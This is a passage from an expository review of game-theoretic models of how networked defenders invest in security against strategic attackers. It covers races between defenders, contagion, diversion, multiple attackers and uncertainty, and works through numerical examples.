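When security costs 80, being observed makes the sites worse off. They would do better to buy no security and accept one loss of 100, but neither would stick to this. If both are unprotected, each has a 50% chance of being attacked, and a site that invests just 1% of the time sends the attacker to the other one. The other site then has the same reason to invest slightly more, and this continues until both invest 80% of the time.

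The same change of timing would also change the result of the fixed Internet game, in which no site invests. If the attacker could see every site's investment probability, each site would have to invest with a probability above 99.7% to deter it. Together the sites would spend about 16.2 billion to prevent a single attack with expected damage of 540 million. This assumes that the attacker can detect tiny differences between 27,106 networks and always picks the weakest. A childless site would also gain little by being the first to invest, since avoiding the attacker's random choice of target would save it an expected loss of only about 20,000.

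### Races between defenders

*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) examines how much defenders spend competing to be better protected than one another when striking costs the attacker nothing. Each of n defenders has one target worth v and can protect it at cost c. The attacker strikes the target least likely to be protected, choosing at random among ties. If c is no more than v, then in the only equilibrium, every defender always protects its target. With ten targets worth 10 each and protection costing 5 per target, the defenders spend 50 in total to avoid one loss of 10.

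If c is greater than v, there is no equilibrium, even though the defenders can choose any probability of protection. Full protection is too expensive, but at any lower level some defender gains by being slightly safer than the others. Nash's theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium here because a defender's payoff jumps when the attacker switches targets.

The results depend on how the attacker breaks ties. Models with a single defender usually assume that an attacker with several equally good targets picks the one that suits the defender best. If two defenders both relied on this assumption, each could expect the attacker to strike the other, and both would leave their targets unprotected.

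In the example with ten targets, the equilibrium costs the defenders five times as much as the best they could do together. This ratio, known as the price of anarchy, grows in proportion to the number of defenders. Lou and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Equilibrium analysis of multi-defender security games*, call such unlimited growth a "corner" case, because the ratio levels off if every target also carries some loss when nobody attacks it. But that loss adds to both the equilibrium cost and the best joint cost, so it lowers the ratio without reducing the wasted spending, which still grows by c with each additional target.

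In *Contagion and Observability In Security Domains*, Bachrach, Draief and Goyal (2016) let defenders choose how much security to buy, and the attacker sees how much each has bought. Two defenders stand to lose 1 each. An attack on a defender with security level s succeeds with probability 1/(1 + s), and in the simplest case each unit of security costs 1. The attacker strikes the less secure defender. If the attack succeeds, it spreads to the other defender with probability q, and must then get past that defender's security too.

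If either defender's security level were predictable, the other could choose a slightly higher one, so in equilibrium both choose at random. Without contagion, the average level is 2/3 and each defender's expected payoff is zero, the same as if it had bought no security and had certainly been destroyed. If both agreed to buy nothing, the attacker would destroy only one of them, and their combined payoff would be 1. Bachrach and colleagues conclude that governments should tax security in such cases, although the usual advice for contagious risks is to subsidise it.

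Contagion weakens the race and lowers the average level, because avoiding the first strike is worth less if the attack may still spread from the neighbour. With q = 0.5, their formula gives an average level of about 0.53. Adding defenders raises it.

The case for a tax also depends on the price of security. In another example by Bachrach and colleagues, security comes in three levels (0, 1 and 2), and a successful attack always spreads. If each level costs 0.18, both defenders choose level 2, although both would be better off at level 1. If each level costs 0.55, there are two equilibria, one with both defenders at level 1, which is the best outcome, and one with both at level 0. A tax would then make the better equilibrium harder to sustain.

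### Defenders with several assets

A company or grid operator usually protects many assets, so protecting one may divert an attack to another. In the model of Lou and colleagues, a defender with k targets must protect all of them to keep the attacker away. Full protection is therefore an equilibrium only if the value of a target, v, is at least kc, where c is the cost of protecting one target. If each target is worth 10 and costs 5 to protect, a defender with three targets would have to spend 15 to avoid a loss of 10.

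Lou and colleagues then simulated attacks that spread along the links of a network. They divided 64 targets among different numbers of defenders, from one to 64, and approximated equilibria by letting the defenders take turns choosing their best responses. They used three kinds of artificial network and parts of three real power grids.

When an attack was unlikely to spread between targets (a probability of 0.1 to 0.3), the best policy was to protect very little. Splitting the network among many defenders led to over-investment, and the total payoff was worst when each defender had one target. When attacks spread easily, the main problem on the artificial networks was too little security, and a moderate number of defenders did worst. With one defender per target, investment was often close to the best level.

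Security at one target also protects neighbouring targets from contagion, and a selfish defender buys too little when it ignores that benefit to others. But security also sends the attacker elsewhere, which pushes a defender to buy too much. A defender with a single target benefits fully from sending the attacker elsewhere, while a defender with several may find the attack going to another of its own targets or returning through the network. In some simulations, the most important central targets lay on the borders between defenders, and no defender found them worth protecting. The good results with 64 defenders therefore seem to come from two errors that happen to cancel out, so they are a poor argument for dividing up the security of a network.

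On the power grids, over-investment was more common even when attacks spread fairly easily, but only with many defenders. More central targets tended to have more security. Where a chain of targets branched off the main network, the target at the junction received most of the security investment, because any attack from the main network had to pass through it. Similarly, sites with more children invest more in the single-attack game. The attacker's incentives explain that result, whereas the defenders' own interest in targets further down the chain can explain this one.

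In *Optimal and Game-Theoretic Deployment of Security Investments in Interdependent Assets*, Hota, Clements and colleagues gave defenders fixed budgets to spread over the links through which an attack could reach their assets. Each unit spent on a link multiplies the probability that an attack gets through by about 0.37 (1/e), so each further unit brings a smaller benefit. Each defender assumes that the attacker will take the route most likely to succeed against each asset. Under these assumptions, the game always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and a standard optimisation program can find each defender's best response.

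Hota and colleagues first tested a model of an industrial control system in which two utilities, each with three remote terminals, shared a corporate network and an equipment supplier. They varied the first utility's share of a total budget of 20 from nothing to half. Expected losses were lower when each utility could also pay to defend the other's assets. The benefit was greatest when one utility had most of the money, and with equal budgets the losses came close to the minimum. Results were similar with 30 terminals for each utility and a total budget of 40.

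A selfish utility can gain by defending another utility's equipment if attacks on its own assets must pass through that equipment. Suppose an attacker can reach three of a rich utility's terminals only through a poor utility's server. Spending one unit on protecting the server cuts the risk to each terminal by 63%, whereas dividing that unit equally among the terminals would cut it by only 28%.

In a second test, based on a failure scenario for solar panels and electric vehicles, one defender received 25%, 33%, 40% or 45% of the total budget. The equilibrium was again closest to the best possible result when the shares were nearly equal. Because the budgets are fixed, both tests measure losses from spending money in the wrong places and cannot show whether defenders spend too much overall. The model also has no diversion effect, since each defender expects an attack on every asset whatever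 the others do.

### Attacks that keep spreading

How much the limit of one transfer matters depends mainly on whether security stops transferred attacks.

Letchford and Vorobeychik (2012), in *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*, study a single defender who protects a whole network. A successful attack on one target spreads to each neighbour with some probability, and can spread onward from there. They assume that only security at the first target matters, because defences often face outwards and do little once an attacker is inside. This corresponds to α = 1 in the single-attack game. The damage from striking a target then depends only on security at that target, so the defender can treat the targets as independent once it has calculated the total damage an attack on each would cause.

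On a tree, this calculation takes time proportional to the number of targets. One method records the expected damage beyond each link, in each direction. A pass from the leaves to the root fills in half of these numbers, and a pass back down fills in the rest. For example, suppose three targets in a line are each worth 100, and an attack spreads along each link with probability 0.5. An attack that reaches the middle target from one end does expected damage of 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 from there on. Striking an end therefore does expected damage of 100 + 0.5 × 150 = 175, compared with 150 if attacks could transfer only once. Striking the middle does expected damage of 200 in both cases.

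Only computing these values takes linear time. To find the best defence, Letchford and Vorobeychik then solve one linear programme for each target the attacker might choose. On networks with loops, they estimate the values by simulating 10,000 attacks, although 1,000 simulations gave nearly the same results.

The same approach extends the sorting algorithm to longer chains when α is 1. The only change is in L̄, the expected damage from striking an unprotected site. In the three-site example where security costs 10, suppose an attack that harms site 2 can then spread to site 3 with probability 0.5. For a strike on site 1, this second step raises the expected damage by 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8, from 86 to 94. Site 1 then invests with probability 0.79 instead of 0.77. The attack probabilities do not change.

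If security also stops transferred attacks, a site in the middle of a chain protects every site beyond it. It ignores this benefit when deciding how much to spend, which is a reason to expect too little security. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) shows that this reason is not conclusive, even when attacks are random. In its model, each agent pays for a probability of being immune, and an infection spreads through all connected agents who are not immune.

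One example is a star network with a central agent and four outer ones, where the infection starts at an agent chosen at random. In equilibrium, the outer agents buy full immunity and the central agent is immune with probability 0.2. In the best arrangement for the group, the central agent is fully immune, which stops the infection from passing between outer agents, and each outer agent is immune with probability 0.2. Expected infections are lower in equilibrium (0.16, compared with 0.64), but the outer agents spend heavily on immunity because the central agent invests so little.

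The printed cost function does not support this equilibrium, since an outer agent would do better with immunity of about 0.45 than with full immunity. The example works if the marginal cost of immunity equals the immunity level up to 0.2, then rises steadily to 0.36 at full immunity. The same choices are then an equilibrium with a total cost, including infections, of about 1.16, compared with 0.96 if the central agent is fully immune instead.

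Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that, under random attacks, the usual expectation of under-investment is right in any equilibrium where all agents on a symmetric network choose the same level of investment. It also holds on trees if the cost of immunity rises steeply enough.

When the attacker observes the agents' investments, the diversion effect also applies. For two linked agents, Acemoglu and colleagues give an equilibrium immunity of 0.66, slightly above the 0.63 that is best for the group. With the same costs and a random attack, each agent would choose only 0.59. In their model, the attacker's cost rises as it concentrates on one target. If this cost rises slowly, the attacker readily switches to weaker targets and agents over-invest. If it rises steeply, the attacker spreads its attacks almost evenly, much like a random attack, and agents under-invest.

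Other models agree that the outcome depends on how closely the sites are connected and what security costs. De Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting shared information in networks*, consider agents who share confidential information, so a breach at one also harms its contacts. When the attacker chooses its target strategically, the agents over-invest in security if they have few contacts or are unlikely to share information. Cerdeiro, Dziubinski and Goyal, in *Contagion Risk and Network Design*, find that an intelligent adversary can lead to too much or too little protection, depending on the cost of protection. They also show that the network's designer can limit the resulting losses by choosing the right pattern of links. A planner therefore has an option besides taxes, subsidies and mandates, at least for networks that are still being built.

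### Several attacks at once

Even if the attacker can strike any of the 2ⁿ combinations of sites, its mixed strategy has a much shorter description, as *Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* shows. The argument uses the family of each site, meaning the site and its parents:

1. A site's expected cost depends on how likely the attacker is to strike each combination of sites in its family. Attacks elsewhere cannot reach it in one transfer.
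2. Two attack strategies that agree on these probabilities for every family therefore give every site the same expected cost. They also give the attacker the same payoff, which is the sum of the sites' losses minus the cost of the strikes.
3. Among all the strategies that agree in this way, one has the highest entropy, which means that it is as random as the family probabilities allow. A standard result shows that this strategy is a product of separate factors, one for each family.

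The attacker's strategy can therefore be one small table per family. If the largest family has k members, no table needs more than 2ᵏ entries. With 100 sites that have three parents each, the tables have 1,600 entries in total, while a full list of combinations would have about 10³⁰.

Suppose, for example, that attacks can transfer from site A to site B and from B to site C. The attacker strikes either no sites or exactly two of the three, choosing each of the four options with probability 1/4. Its decisions about the three sites are not independent, because any two determine the third. But only strikes on A and B affect B, and only strikes on B and C affect C. Within each of these pairs, the strikes have the same probabilities as two independent fair coin tosses. An attacker who tossed a separate fair coin for each site would therefore give every site the same expected result as this one.

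The saving disappears when a site has many parents. A site with 30 parents would need a table with more than 2 billion entries, and the largest networks on the Internet have far more neighbours than that. The result also covers only how to store an equilibrium, not how to find one. Neither the sorting algorithm nor the method for trees applies once the attacker can strike several sites together.

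### Several attackers

*Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* justifies modelling a single attacker partly by arguing that many attackers can be viewed as one. This is reasonable if they coordinate. If they act separately, the paper's extension to several attackers gives a different result, because they can free-ride on one another. Each attacker benefits from damage to its targets, whoever causes it, but spends resources only on its own strikes.

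Suppose there is one site, which loses 100 if it is attacked while unprotected. Security costs the site 36, and a strike costs an attacker 20. A single attacker strikes with probability 0.36, and the site invests with probability 0.8. With two attackers, in one equilibrium each strikes with probability 0.2. The probability of at least one strike is still 0.36, because the site must still be indifferent between investing and not investing. But each attacker has less reason to strike, because the other may cause the damage anyway. The site can therefore lower its probability of investing to 0.75 before a strike becomes worthwhile. Expected damage rises from 7.2 to 9, although the site is no more likely to be attacked. In other equilibria, one attacker never strikes and the other behaves as if it were alone.

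The compact description of attack strategies carries over to several attackers, with a separate set of tables for each, but the characterisation of the equilibria and the algorithms do not. If attackers can use any mixed strategy, Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. If each attacker must decide about each site independently, it is not known whether an equilibrium always exists. Nash's theorem does not apply in this case because it requires that players can mix any two of their strategies. For example, an attacker who decides about each site independently could not toss one coin to choose between striking two sites and striking neither.

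The learning rules from the Internet experiments could be run with several attackers, but the 2017 paper leaves this for future work.

### What the two sides know and want

The sites in the single-attack game know the attacker's costs exactly. According to *Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security*, a 2010 model by Johnson, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang instead treats the source of the risk as uncertain. Their model is a Bayesian game, in which players do not know some parameters and act on their beliefs about them.

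In an example with a single site, the site again loses 100 if it is attacked while unprotected. The attacker knows its own cost of striking, but the site believes that cost is equally likely to be 20 or 60. An attacker with a cost of 20 strikes only if the site invests with probability 0.8 or less, and an attacker with a cost of 60 strikes only if that probability is 0.4 or less.

If security costs 30, the site invests with probability 0.8. The low-cost attacker strikes 60% of the time and the high-cost one never does, so the overall probability of an attack is 0.3. If security costs 70, the site invests with probability 0.4, the low-cost attacker always strikes, and the high-cost one strikes 40% of the time. Averaging the two attackers' costs would give 40 and an investment probability of 0.6, which is wrong in both cases. The price of security determines which type of attacker is indifferent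 between striking and not striking, and the site's investment depends on that type.

Sites may also misjudge what an attacker wants. *Network Security under Heterogeneous Cyber-Risk Profiles and Contagion* (Botteghi, Centonze and colleagues, 2026) combines contagion with a security game in which attackers and defenders value the same parts of a network differently. In the three-site example with security at 10, suppose the attacker values damage to site 3 at twice what site 3 loses. To make the attacker indifferent, site 3 then has to invest with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5. Site 1 has to invest with probability 0.80 instead of 0.77, because attacks can transfer from there to site 3. The attack probabilities stay the same. A site that estimated the attacker's interest from its own losses would invest too little.

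Attackers who risk being caught may limit their strikes even when no rule restricts them to one. In a 2009 model by Fultz and Grossklags, which the 2017 paper also describes, attackers can strike any number of sites, but each attack makes capture and a fine more likely. If every attack added the same amount to the expected fine, the effect would be the same as a fixed cost per strike, like C⁰. The expected fine limits the number of attacks differently from a fixed cost only if it grows faster than the number of attacks. Sites in this model can also choose between contributing to the safety of the whole network and paying for their own.

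Both sides may be wrong about the network itself. Letchford and Vorobeychik represent this with a probability ε of being mistaken about whether any two targets are linked. Even a small ε matters in a large, sparse network because so many pairs of targets have no link. If the map shows 1,000 targets and 4,000 links, an ε of 0.01 implies that about 40 of those links do not exist and that the map omits nearly 5,000 real ones.

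Letchford and Vorobeychik also allow for accidents, by giving the defender a probability that a failure is deliberate rather than random. In the single-attack game with α = 1, adding accidents would change the result on deterrence. Suppose each site has a probability g of an accident that does the same harm as a direct strike and that security would also prevent. A site then invests if g plus the probability of a strike exceeds its threshold Δ̂. If g is below the threshold, the attacker can strike with a probability of only Δ̂ − g before the site always invests. If g is above the threshold at every site, all the sites invest because of accidents alone, and the attacker never strikes. Full deterrence is then an equilibrium even though the attacker cannot see the defences.
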